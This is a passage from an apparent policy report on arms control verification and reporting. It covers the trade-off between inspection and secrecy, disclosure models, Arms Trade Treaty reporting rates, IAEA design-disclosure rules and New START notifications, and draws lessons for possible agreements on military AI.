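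The strongest evidence comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, because the United States and the Soviet Union first failed to reach an agreement and then succeeded. In the talks of 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. For the 1987 treaty, it suggested access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals objected more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. However, Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks, so the success cannot be attributed to the improved method alone.

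These cases show that the trade-off matters, but not how often it is decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety. The arms races involved account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it doesn't establish how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also judge the trade-off's severity largely from what officials wrote about inspections, and a government that disliked a deal for other reasons could always blame espionage.

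Other writers put politics first. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that America's rivals want to overturn the stability that arms control is supposed to preserve. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) addresses whether adversaries will negotiate at all before it addresses how they could enforce an agreement. Both points help explain periods without any agreements, but they are less useful for explaining why the same governments limited battleships and not aircraft.

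### Why some technologies are harder to open up

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), trace much of the difference to two properties of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology are likely to learn about much else.

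| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space weapons since 1970: almost no agreements |

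Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner a "dead zone". They examined 24 military technologies over 29 periods and found strong support for their theory in 23 periods, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. They did the coding themselves, and some of the support is weak. For example, they count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, although states may have seen little reason to limit them.

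The account of anti-satellite weapons is more persuasive. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to show how Moscow could verify that the shuttle was harmless. In June 1979, while these talks were stalling, the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles, so bad relations alone cannot explain why the anti-satellite talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed for a ban on anti-satellite weapons could disclose enough information to create "an unacceptable risk".

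Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. To tell a military system from a civilian one, inspectors might need to see its inner workings, which could reveal secrets about many other systems. The United States and China already face a version of this problem. In 2024 their presidents stated that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* points out that turning this statement into a commitment others can rely on would require understanding how each military is integrating AI, which both keep secret.

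Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on how states use a technology instead of limits on what they possess. Other states can observe an action's effects without seeing the code, but only after the damage has occurred.

### When silence is bad news

Two economics papers from 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, reached a far more hopeful result about disclosure. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, and may stay silent but cannot lie. If customers assume that a silent seller's goods are average, every seller with better goods will speak up. The average among the silent sellers then falls, so the best of those who remain speak up too. This continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by speaking, so customers can correctly assume that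 a silent seller's goods are the worst.

Coe and Vaynman use similar reasoning. They assume that a state will publish any information that helps it, with or without a treaty, so inspections can only add information that hurts it.

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the result no longer holds when disclosure harms the discloser. Suppose, as an illustration, that many states have network detectors with quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each state wants others to think highly of its detector, and that proving a score exposes secrets worth 10 points to the state. States that score below 20 then stay silent. Outsiders assume that a silent state scores 10 on average, so a state with exactly 20 ends up with 10 whether it discloses its score or not. If the exposed secrets are worth 30 points, every state below 60 stays silent. If they are worth 50 or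 more, no state gains by disclosing, and silence reveals nothing about quality.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) models disclosure when outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose again that proving a score is free, but that each state has only an even chance of having tested its detector, and a state without results cannot prove that it has none. Any state with a score below about 41 can then stay silent and pass for one that never ran a test. The "where consistent with national security" clause in the 2026 summit text lets states hide poor results in the same way. Requiring states to declare that a report exists would remove this cover.

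American officials in effect made the Grossman-Milgrom inference about Iraq when they treated its refusal to open up as proof of guilt. The inference was unsound because Saddam had much to lose from openness. A state may also withhold information that is favorable to it. Coe and Vaynman cite work by David Lindsey and Branislav Slantchev showing that a state may hide its military strength, even at the risk of war, because an opponent who knew about it would prepare countermeasures.

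### Withholding evidence about others

States also withhold what they know about one another. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson have studied governments that detect a violation of an agreement and hesitate to disclose it. The main reason, as Vaynman (2021) summarises it in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, is that the evidence may reveal how the government obtained it. Suppose state B intercepts messages showing that a rival's targeting software has failed badly. If B publishes them, the rival will learn which channel to close, and B will miss the next failure. Carnegie and Carson also find that publicising one state's cheating can weaken other states' reasons to comply.

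Vaynman notes that commercial satellite pictures ease the first problem, because a government can publish them without exposing its own satellites. They are less useful for software, since a photograph of a data centre does not show how a model performed in tests.

Rules that require states to declare their own systems do not address this kind of gap, which can also leave an international body worse informed than some of its members.

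### Who discloses least

Taken together, the models suggest that states will disclose least when they are in the lead, develop the technology or have weaknesses to hide.

A leading state has the most to lose if others learn its methods. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this to frontier AI, arguing that if a temporary lead could become permanent, the leader has little reason to join a scheme that warns others of its progress, while a state that is behind may welcome the warning. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, makes a related claim about China. It says China favours international control of AI partly because it is behind in critical areas and partly because it intends to cheat. But China refused to endorse the voluntary 2026 summit text, which fits poorly with a strong preference for international control.

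In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that has successfully armed wants its rival to know, because it can then demand better terms. We should therefore expect leading states to advertise what their AI systems can do but keep secret how they work and where they fail.

The developer of a shared system holds the code, the test results and the trade secrets, so it has the most to lose from disclosure, while its partners get much of the benefit. In the invented alliance, B and C would use A's test report to protect their own networks, but A would suffer most if the report leaked. The developer also gains something from disclosure, because informed partners can report faults that its own testers missed.

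A state has reason to hide its weaknesses from everyone. If A disclosed that its detector misses stolen passwords, an attacker could exploit the gap, and B might stop relying on A. Britain similarly feared that France would stop relying on it.

The states most likely to be open are therefore those with good but unremarkable systems and few other secrets that openness might expose. States that others wrongly fear are also likely to be open. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But they also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would reduce the Soviet incentive to attack. Reporting records can show whether such states do report more, but not their motives.

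### Three inspections or seven

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues more broadly that better monitoring of AI can expose more secrets and so make agreement harder. He opens with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

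In Daley's view, neither number came from science, and each reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept. Science could not settle the number because it depended partly on how much Khrushchev would lose if he were caught, which seismologists could not work out. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test site. Seven inspections would find the test with a probability of 35%, and three with a probability of 15%. With the payoffs from the earlier example, deterrence requires a one-in-three chance of detection, so seven inspections are enough and three are not. But if the cheat would lose 60 instead of 20 by being caught, a one-in-seven chance is enough, and three inspections will do.

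Daley imagines an AI agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. To check the declarations, inspectors would want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily its owner uses them. They could also use this information to work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its military.

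AI analysis would increase how much an inspection reveals. Software could combine even a narrow set of inspection data with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate a laboratory's schedule. The host state would also have to consider what later software might extract from the same records. It would therefore restrict access, which would make the other side less certain and lead it to ask for more. Domestic opponents of the deal would then cite the uncertainty as proof that nobody could verify the deal.

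The 1963 dispute supports only part of this argument. Governments made a political judgement about what proof was adequate, then dropped from the ban the kind of test that required inspectors. The dispute does not show that better monitoring does harm, because the seismologists' instruments were too weak and better ones would have reduced the need for visits. Daley mentions that governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a ban.

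Later experience with remote monitoring suggests the opposite. The system built to monitor the 1996 test-ban treaty uses a worldwide network of sensors to detect explosions. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites allowed the missile talks of the early 1970s to succeed after a 1964 proposal had failed. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the missiles, which had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. On either account, better information gathered from outside helped the two sides agree without inspectors.

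Vaynman's 2021 article gives Daley firmer support. It separates monitoring from outside a country from monitoring that needs the host's consent. A satellite photographs a base whether or not there is a treaty, so an agreement that relies on satellites exposes nothing extra. If a device is inside the base, however, the host has to know what it collects. The host can point a fixed camera at one door, but it cannot easily check what an AI system infers from the pictures, and the inspecting state won't want to reveal its algorithms. Vaynman concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely and AI makes them less likely. This was a forecast, since no arms control regime then used AI for monitoring.

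The Treaty on Open Skies, under which members agreed to allow surveillance flights, shows that such fears can persist after states sign a treaty. When the United States withdrew in 2020, a prominent argument in the American debate was that Russia had used the flights to gather intelligence on critical infrastructure.

### Replies to Daley

The 1987 missile treaty suggests that negotiators can reverse the cycle Daley describes. The treaty's negotiators narrowed the inspections and still obtained enough assurance, because deterrence does not require certainty. Daley proposes a similar approach for AI, which he calls "filterability". The monitoring system would separate information about compliance from all other information, and the host could check what had left the building. Daley says that its effectiveness against a hostile state is conjecture, and the technical trials of methods that protect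 secrets are directly relevant to that question.

Baker is more optimistic. He expects that, with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of checking large AI training runs could be reduced to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed. Countries might have to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. His argument depends on developing secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Like any approach based on accounting for chips, it does not extend to small systems such as A's detector.

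Another reply is that Daley may overstate how much an agreement would reveal. A rival can already study satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, so only the additional exposure from inspections counts against a deal. Vaynman's work suggests that this may not reassure the host, because one minor detail could complete the rival's picture from other sources, and the host cannot know in advance which detail that will be.

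An outside body could also inspect both sides and report only whether each had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the trade-off altogether. But both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and to keep spies out. States have a reason to doubt that it could keep spies out, because the CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

Finally, secrecy has its own disadvantages. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that governments facing a dangerous technology plan for the worst when they don't know what an adversary has. An agreement that reduces this uncertainty therefore has benefits beyond lower spending on weapons. In the worked example, the host refused a deal that exposed information worth 8 and saved 6. If a more dangerous rivalry raised the saving to 9, the host would accept the same inspections, even without better inspection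 technology. Panda and McKeon think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and expect the same for AI.

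## What reporting records show about late, missing and confidential returns

No international agreement yet requires governments to report each year on their military AI. Governments have filed yearly returns on arms transfers, military budgets and biological laboratories for decades, and the records show how often they file late, leave columns blank or keep their returns confidential.

### Four yearly forms

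| System | What states report | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | Exports and imports of seven categories of major weapon, plus small arms | Voluntary, open to all UN members | 31 May |
| UN report on military expenditures | Military spending in the latest financial year | Voluntary, open to all UN members | 30 April |
| Arms Trade Treaty annual report | Authorised or actual exports and imports of the same kinds of weapon | Legally binding on parties | 31 May |
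| Biological Weapons Convention confidence-building returns | Laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants and relevant laws | Expected of parties, but not legally binding | 15 April |

In 1987, 17 states submitted the first returns under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) gives a record 113 returns for 2024, up from 105 the year before. About three-fifths of the convention's parties therefore submitted one in 2024. It is not possible to tell from the total how many returns were late or how much information they contained.

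Participation in the Register has varied from year to year. Nijs (2026) counts 65 returns for 2021, 79 for 2022, 72 for 2023, 76 for 2024 and 72 for 2025 in *Status of Reporting*, a set of slides from the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat. The 72 states that reported for 2025 are little more than a third of the UN's members. UNODA still estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the global arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently.

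That estimate looks doubtful for 2024. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists the states that had filed a Register return by 5 October 2025, and the United States, Russia and France are not among them, though some may have filed since. Even so, the same number of returns could cover most of the trade in one year and much less in another.

The Arms Trade Treaty has the most detailed record, because its secretariat publishes how many reports were due and outside researchers read the public ones. According to Nijs, by August 2026 parties had filed 53 of the 61 reports due for 2015 (87%), 78 of the 113 due for 2024 (69%) and 70 of the 115 due for 2025 (61%).

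### One year of treaty reports

Percentages like these do not distinguish between five different outcomes. A state may file nothing, file late, declare that it has nothing to report, withhold its report from the public, or give totals that reveal little. Reporting on 2024 transfers, as it stood on 5 October 2025, included all five.

Of the 113 states due to report, 50 filed by the deadline, including a week's grace, and another 22 filed late. The other 41 had filed nothing, so the participation rate was 64%. Of the 72 reports filed, 22 were closed, meaning that only the secretariat and other parties could read them. Only nine reports were both late and closed, according to Stohl and Bramlett's country lists.

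| | Public | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Late | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Not filed | | | 41 |
| All states due to report | 50 | 22 | 113 |

Only 37 states, about a third of those due to report, had filed both on time and in public.

In 13 of the 50 public reports, the state declared that it had exported nothing. Four of those states (Madagascar, Monaco, Palau and Sierra Leone) also declared that they had imported nothing. A "nil" declaration is useful because others could later prove it false. Chile and Costa Rica reported only imports, but neither is on the list of states that declared nil exports, so a reader can't tell whether they had no exports or left the section blank.

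Iceland is the clearest case of a state reporting only totals. It gave the number of items it exported and imported but did not name any of the countries it traded with. Other states left out some of the country names. Denmark and Norway, for example, wrote that many of their small arms exports had gone to "multiple states".

States combine their figures to different degrees, so the best count of informative reports comes from the ATT Monitor, a project of the campaign coalition Control Arms. It counts a report only if the report is public, separates the figures by type of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes authorised transfers from actual ones, and gives either the number of items or their value. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), only 26 states, or 23% of those due to report, met this standard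 for 2024.

By then parties had filed 77 reports, and Costa and Holtom (2026), in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers*, count 24 of these as confidential. About half of the 53 public reports were usable. Although the participation rate was 68%, fewer than one party in four had published a usable record of who had sold what to whom.

### Marking what is missing

The treaty lets states leave out commercially sensitive or national-security information. But its recommended form, unlike the texts on military AI, has yes and no boxes for states to indicate whether they have withheld anything.

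In 15 of the 50 public reports for 2024, states acknowledged withholding some information. Poland stated that its figures left out donations to Ukraine. Belgium named the type of missile it had sent to Ukraine but withheld the number "for security reasons". Readers of either report therefore know that the true total is higher than the published one.

States can also use the form to report value instead of quantity, which protects sensitive details without withholding everything. Australia gave the value of the combat drones it sent to Ukraine but not their number. Sweden published quantities for some of its major weapons but classified the value.

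Four states sent the treaty secretariat their UN Register return instead of the treaty's own form. The secretariat accepts these returns, but they have no box for declaring withheld data. The Netherlands added written notes about what it had withheld. Canada, Greece and the United Kingdom did not, so readers cannot tell from their reports whether they withheld anything.

### How far reporting has really declined

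Much of the fall in the reporting rate from 87% to 69% in ten years comes from the treaty's growth rather than a loss of interest. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), 83% of the 61 states that were already due to report for 2015 had filed for 2024 by March 2026. The rate for all parties was then 68%, which implies a rate of about half among the 52 states whose duty to report began later. Many newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers, so they have little to base a report on.

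Comparing the latest year with earlier ones also misleads, because late reports keep arriving. For 2024, the rate was 44% at the deadline, 64% four months later, 68% the following March and 69% in August 2026. Comparing rates at the first annual conference after each deadline is fairer. On that basis, Nijs shows that the rate fell from 72% for 2015 to 54% for 2017, then recovered slowly and unevenly to 64% for 2024 and 61% for 2025.

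The share of due reports that arrived on time has never exceeded 50%, and it was 41% for 2025. Punctuality can look higher when calculated as a share of the reports filed. In March 2026 Nijs used this method and put punctuality for 2024 at 65%. The same 50 on-time reports were 44% of the reports due.

The share of filed reports that were closed to the public rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020, then settled at around 30%. Some states have switched between public and closed reporting. Finland reported publicly for seven years, closed its report for 2022, closed only the import half for 2023, and returned to full publication for 2024. Paraguay closed its 2024 report after publishing earlier ones.

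Almost half of the reports for 2015 passed the ATT Monitor's content test, compared with fewer than a quarter for 2024. However, Control Arms (2026) found that more states separated their figures by weapon type for 2024 than for 2023, and that more distinguished authorised transfers from actual ones.

### Which states file

Stohl and Bramlett list 113 states that were due to report for 2024. The UN classes 41 of them as least developed countries or small island developing states. By October 2025, 15 of those 41 states (37%) had filed, compared with 57 of the other 72 (79%).

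This gap is the best evidence that a shortage of staff matters. The comparison does not adjust for how long a state has belonged to the treaty or how many weapons it trades, but it fits what governments report about themselves. At the working group's March 2026 meeting, delegations mentioned limited staff and weak coordination between ministries. Paraguay described difficulty combining information from different institutions and matching its administrative records to customs data.

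Staffing cannot fully explain the missing reports. Nine of the poor or small island states filed on time, while Austria, Estonia, France and Hungary had filed nothing by October. The French government publishes an annual report to parliament on arms exports that includes transfers it refused, so neither secrecy nor a lack of records explains its missing treaty report.

### Weighing the other explanations

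Secrecy explains blank entries and confidential reports better than it explains missing reports, since a state that fears publicity can file confidentially. Disclosure models predict that states will withhold information when revealing it would harm their interests, and the gaps in figures on weapons for Ukraine fit this prediction well.

Many confidential treaty reports keep little information secret. Ten of the 22 states that made their treaty reports for 2024 confidential also filed public returns with the UN Register for that year. Cyprus's public return declared no exports or imports. China's covered its exports of major weapons, although its confidential report may contain more, such as data on small arms.

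The same pattern appears in initial reports under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which describe each state's laws and controls. At least 85% of the states that kept these reports private had described their transfer controls publicly under another UN agreement, according to the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2024). Some officials may have chosen confidentiality simply as a precaution.

Reporting fatigue is a common complaint. *Transparency and reporting and use of information*, from the British policy forum Wilton Park, mentions both the administrative burden and doubts about how useful the reports are. However, long-standing reporters show few signs of giving up, as 49 of the 53 states that reported for 2015 also reported for 2023. Of the 41 states with no report on file for 2024, 18 had reported at least once before. Six of those 18 were missing only the 2024 report, which looks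 more like lateness than fatigue.

The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) has no penalty for missing a report. According to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026), the parties' August 2026 conference "reiterated its expectation" that states would file, and referred those having difficulty to assistance. The lack of a penalty may help explain why many reports are not filed on time, but it cannot explain why some states file and others do not, since none of them faces a penalty.

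Neighbours may influence one another's reporting, but this is hard to establish. Five states in the eastern Caribbean (Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines) have never filed, perhaps because they are following one another or because their ministries are too small for the task. Benin is a counterexample, since it filed publicly and on time for 2024, when three of its four neighbours had filed nothing and the fourth, Nigeria, filed a late, confidential report.

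### Whether a legal duty helps

Comparing reports to the voluntary Register with reports under the treaty gives a rough indication of what a binding treaty adds. For transfers in 2015, the first year of treaty reporting, Costa and Holtom found that 23 states reported on small arms to the Register and 58 did so under the treaty. Nine African states had reported small arms transfers to the Register before the treaty, and eight more have reported such transfers since. Costa and Holtom credit the treaty with a significant increase in reporting.

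Parties to the treaty are also more likely to report to the Register. By October 2025, 68 states had filed Register returns for 2024. Of these, 62 were parties to the treaty and six were among the roughly 80 UN members outside it. Joining the treaty may have led governments to set up reporting offices and make reporting a habit. But governments that join a treaty requiring openness were probably more willing to be open in the first place, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

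This modestly supports a binding duty to report on military AI. It would probably produce more returns than an invitation would, though many would be late and some would contain very little.

### What has been tried

The remedy with the clearest result is letting states use one report for both the treaty and the UN Register. Since 2021 the treaty's reporting form has had a box that states can tick to let the secretariat pass their report on to the Register. They ticked it on 39% of the reports for 2021 and 59% of those for 2025. A UN expert group concluded that reports passed on in this way had increased reporting to the Register, particularly from Africa and from Latin America and the Caribbean. UNODA also ran training workshops in the same period, which may explain some of the increase.

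Few states use the treaty's online reporting tool, and their share fell from 18% for 2018 to 8% for 2025. When the secretariat presented the results of a survey on the tool, only 20 of the 118 parties had answered. They attributed the low use to a lack of awareness or training and a preference for a document they could edit offline. A separate platform for exchanging information among parties has never served that purpose.

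Some long-absent states have begun reporting after help and reminders. The Bahamas and Guyana filed their first reports for 2024, nine years after their first reports were due, and the Central African Republic and Togo filed their first for 2025. In the year to October 2025, states also submitted 28 overdue reports for earlier years. The effect of assistance is uncertain because the published counts do not compare states that received help with similar states that did not. In 2022, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, published a practical guide to the military expenditures report, another of the four forms, to make it easier to complete.

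One simple remedy is for states to explain why they withhold figures. For decades, Sweden declined to tell the UN Register how many missiles it exported and did not publicly explain why. It has now explained the practice in the treaty's working group. The numbers are still secret, but other states no longer have to guess whether the omission is policy or concealment. Costa and Holtom suggest that states could also use the group to explain closed reports and totals.

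An agreement on military AI could adopt the first and last of these remedies with little extra work. It could ask for documents that ministries already produce, such as records of which uses they have tested a system for, and hold regular meetings where partners can ask about anything missing.

### What a count of returns cannot establish

A state can file on time and still leave out a great deal. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports under the treaty for 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research group, ranked it the world's tenth-largest importer of small arms in that period. The UK's report for 2024 was the first to include imports. Each earlier report would still count as a success in a participation rate.

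Readers could in principle catch such omissions by comparing one state's reported exports with another's reported imports, but the two rarely match. The ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 major weapons exported in the public reports for 2024 and about 30,000 imported, largely because many of the biggest importers do not belong to the treaty. Confidential reports and unnamed partners further reduce the number of transfers that can be matched. Some states also report the transfers they authorised, which can exceed what they delivered. None of the four systems routinely sends inspectors to check a return against what a state holds, whereas nuclear inspectors do check states' declarations this way.

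A state that doesn't file a report may not be hiding anything. Lebanon and San Marino have never filed an annual report under the treaty, yet both filed a Register return for 2024.

The treaty's record also covers only China among the governments that matter most for military AI. China files on time but keeps its reports confidential. The United States signed the treaty but announced in 2019 that it would not join, and Russia is not a party, so how either country would behave under a binding duty to report on software is guesswork.

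Finally, annual reporting is slow even when every state meets the deadline. A weapon exported in January 2024 did not have to appear in a treaty report until the end of May 2025, almost 17 months later. If the invented alliance used the same calendar, A would not have to report its March test results until May of the following year, seven months after the detector's full launch.

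## When arms control requires a new weapon to be disclosed

Annual returns cover the past year, but other arms control rules tie disclosure to a step in the life of the weapon or plant, such as the decision to build it, its first test or its entry into service. The choice of step determines what the recipients can do with the information. Inspectors who are told about a nuclear plant before construction begins can visit while it is being built, and other governments can object while stopping it would still cost little. A government that is told about a missile launch the day before can do little except tell its radar crews to expect it.

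### The deadlines on one timeline

| Stage | Deadline | Rule | What the state discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | On the decision to build or to authorise building, whichever is earlier | Modified Code 3.1 | Preliminary design of a nuclear facility |
| Before construction | 180 days before building starts | Modified Code 3.1 | Full questionnaire based on construction plans |
| Before use | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Old Code 3.1 | First design information |
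| Before use | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Modified Code 3.1 | The design as built |
| Before use | 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile leaves the factory | New START | The missile's departure |
| Before use | 24 hours before launch | 1988 US-Soviet agreement | Date, launch area and impact area |
| Before use | Before launch, with no set number of hours | Hague Code of Conduct | Class of rocket, launch window, area and direction |
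| At deployment | Five days after a change | New START | Changes to the weapons on the treaty's lists |
| At deployment | 15 to 30 days after notice | START I | Exhibition of a new missile variant |
| In service | Every six months | New START | Updated lists of all weapons covered |
| Afterwards | Within a year of first deployment | Vienna Document | Demonstration of a new type of equipment |

The Hague Code and the Vienna Document are political commitments. The other rules are legally binding on the states that accepted them, although START I and New START have both expired.

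### Before construction: Code 3.1

Code 3.1 is the part of a state's detailed arrangements with the IAEA that sets when the state must provide information about its nuclear facilities. The 1976 version was based on the view that inspectors needed a plant's design only to plan how they would account for the material inside, so they had no use for it until material was due to arrive. The 1992 version reflects the view that inspectors should know about the plant itself.

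The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement* (2017), a template for these arrangements, has the state disclose a plant's design in stages. The state first submits a preliminary design and adds detail as the plans develop. It then submits a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, describing the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. The later submissions correct the early information, which is bound to be rough. The agency can agree to a later date if the state cannot supply everything on time. The state may also mark information as confidential, and inspectors can examine some of it on the state's own premises.

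Iran's case shows why the disclosure deadline matters. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had not yet brought nuclear material there, so under the old rule its deadline for reporting the plant's design had not arrived. In February 2003 Iran accepted the modified rule. Four years later, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified rule and returning to the old one. It argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that neither party could change the agreed arrangements alone, and that nothing in Iran's safeguards agreement allowed for a suspension.

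In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced the plant publicly and accused Iran of having concealed it. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, after it had gone back to the old rule, and was therefore well ahead of its deadline. The IAEA had received information that design work began in 2006, when even Iran accepted that the modified rule applied.

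Enrichment at Fordow started in December 2011. Under the old rule, Iran could have waited until the first half of that year to disclose the plant. By Iran's own account of when it decided to build it, the modified rule would have given the agency notice about three and a half years earlier. Iran also relied on the old rule when it at first refused visits to a reactor under construction at Arak, arguing that no design information was due yet. The agency maintained that it had the right to check a design whether or not nuclear material had arrived.

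It was less clear that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement than the agency's firm tone suggested. The IAEA's legal adviser told its board in March 2009 that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the detailed arrangements under the agreement. But the agency had accepted for years that the old timetable satisfied the agreement itself, so the adviser found it difficult to conclude that using it was in itself a breach. In 2011 the board did find Syria in non-compliance for secretly building a reactor and failing to supply its design under Code 3.1. Syria had never told the agency about the reactor, whereas the dispute with Iran was about timing.

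Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to apply the modified rule again, but it stopped doing so in February 2021. In June 2025 it announced another enrichment plant. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, before inspectors had seen the new plant.

A deadline counted from a government's decision gives the longest warning of any in the table, but it is hard to enforce because only the government knows when it decided. At Fordow, the agency could at least compare Iran's account with satellite pictures of the construction.

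### Before use: notice of missile launches

A test missile and an attacking missile look alike to an early-warning radar, so governments announce tests beforehand. In an agreement signed in Moscow on 31 May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads should land. It remains valid for four days, so a short weather delay does not require a new one. The two sides send the notices through dedicated centres they agreed to set up in 1987.

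The notice contains almost nothing about the missile. It does not give the purpose of the test or describe what is new about the weapon, and it is not followed by a report on whether the test succeeded. The rule was acceptable in the Cold War partly because the notice revealed so little. The other side's sensors would detect the launch anyway, and a launch without notice would be obvious immediately.

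Notice can still fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a scientific rocket after notifying Russia, but the message did not reach the crews of Russia's warning radars. The crews reported a possible missile attack, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. The 1988 agreement did not cover Norwegian research rockets, but the same internal failure could undermine any notification system.

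The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends advance notice of missile launches to more countries and to rockets that carry satellites. Subscribing states send notices before launches, but the code does not specify how far in advance. Each year they also outline their missile policies and report the number and general class of missiles they launched. More than 140 states have subscribed, including the United States, Russia and India, but China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

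States still disagree about giving notice of missile launches. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called for at least a day's notice of launches of long-range missiles and space rockets. Russia's Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as untenable, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT. China has no launch-notification agreement with the United States, but it warned Washington before it fired a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024. A state may give notice even when no agreement requires it, because a misunderstanding would hurt it too.

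### At deployment: New START

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had the fullest disclosure rules. The two countries signed it on 8 April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

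A physical event brought a new weapon under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. A nuclear-armed heavy bomber counted once its airframe first left the assembly building, a missile once it first left the factory, and a submarine's missile launchers once the submarine was in the water. Neither side had to establish when the other had made a decision, and satellites could observe many of the events.

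The disclosures then worked together:

- Every six months each side gave the other updated lists of its weapons, launchers and bases, with a unique identification number for each missile and bomber.
- Between these exchanges it generally reported changes within five days, for example when it moved a missile from a base to a repair plant.
- Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors heard how many warheads each deployed missile carried, chose one missile and counted. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design.
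- The two sides also exchanged telemetry, the performance data that a missile transmits in flight, from up to five test launches a year.

Inspectors checked the lists, which gave each side a reason to keep its own accurate. By February 2023 the US State Department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications between the two countries, or almost six notifications a day. Baker places New START's system among the strongest in nuclear arms control. None of these systems has a known major failure, although some failures may have gone undiscovered.

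New types of missile brought extra duties. The U.S. Department of Defense has published the blank forms that officials filled in. The form for a prototype missile has fields for its length and diameter to the nearest centimetre, its identification number, its location and the date. The form for a declared new type adds more technical data and the place of an exhibition, where the other side's inspectors could examine the missile and confirm the measurements. Under START I, the 1991 predecessor, an exhibition of a new missile variant had to take place 15 to 30 days after the notice that announced it, according to the treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

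New START defined a new type of missile mainly by its body. A missile qualified if it differed from every type already declared in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than 3% in its length or first-stage diameter. The length excluded the front section, which carries the warheads. This made sense for counting missiles, but a government could put something quite new on the front of an old missile without it counting as a new type.

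### The Avangard

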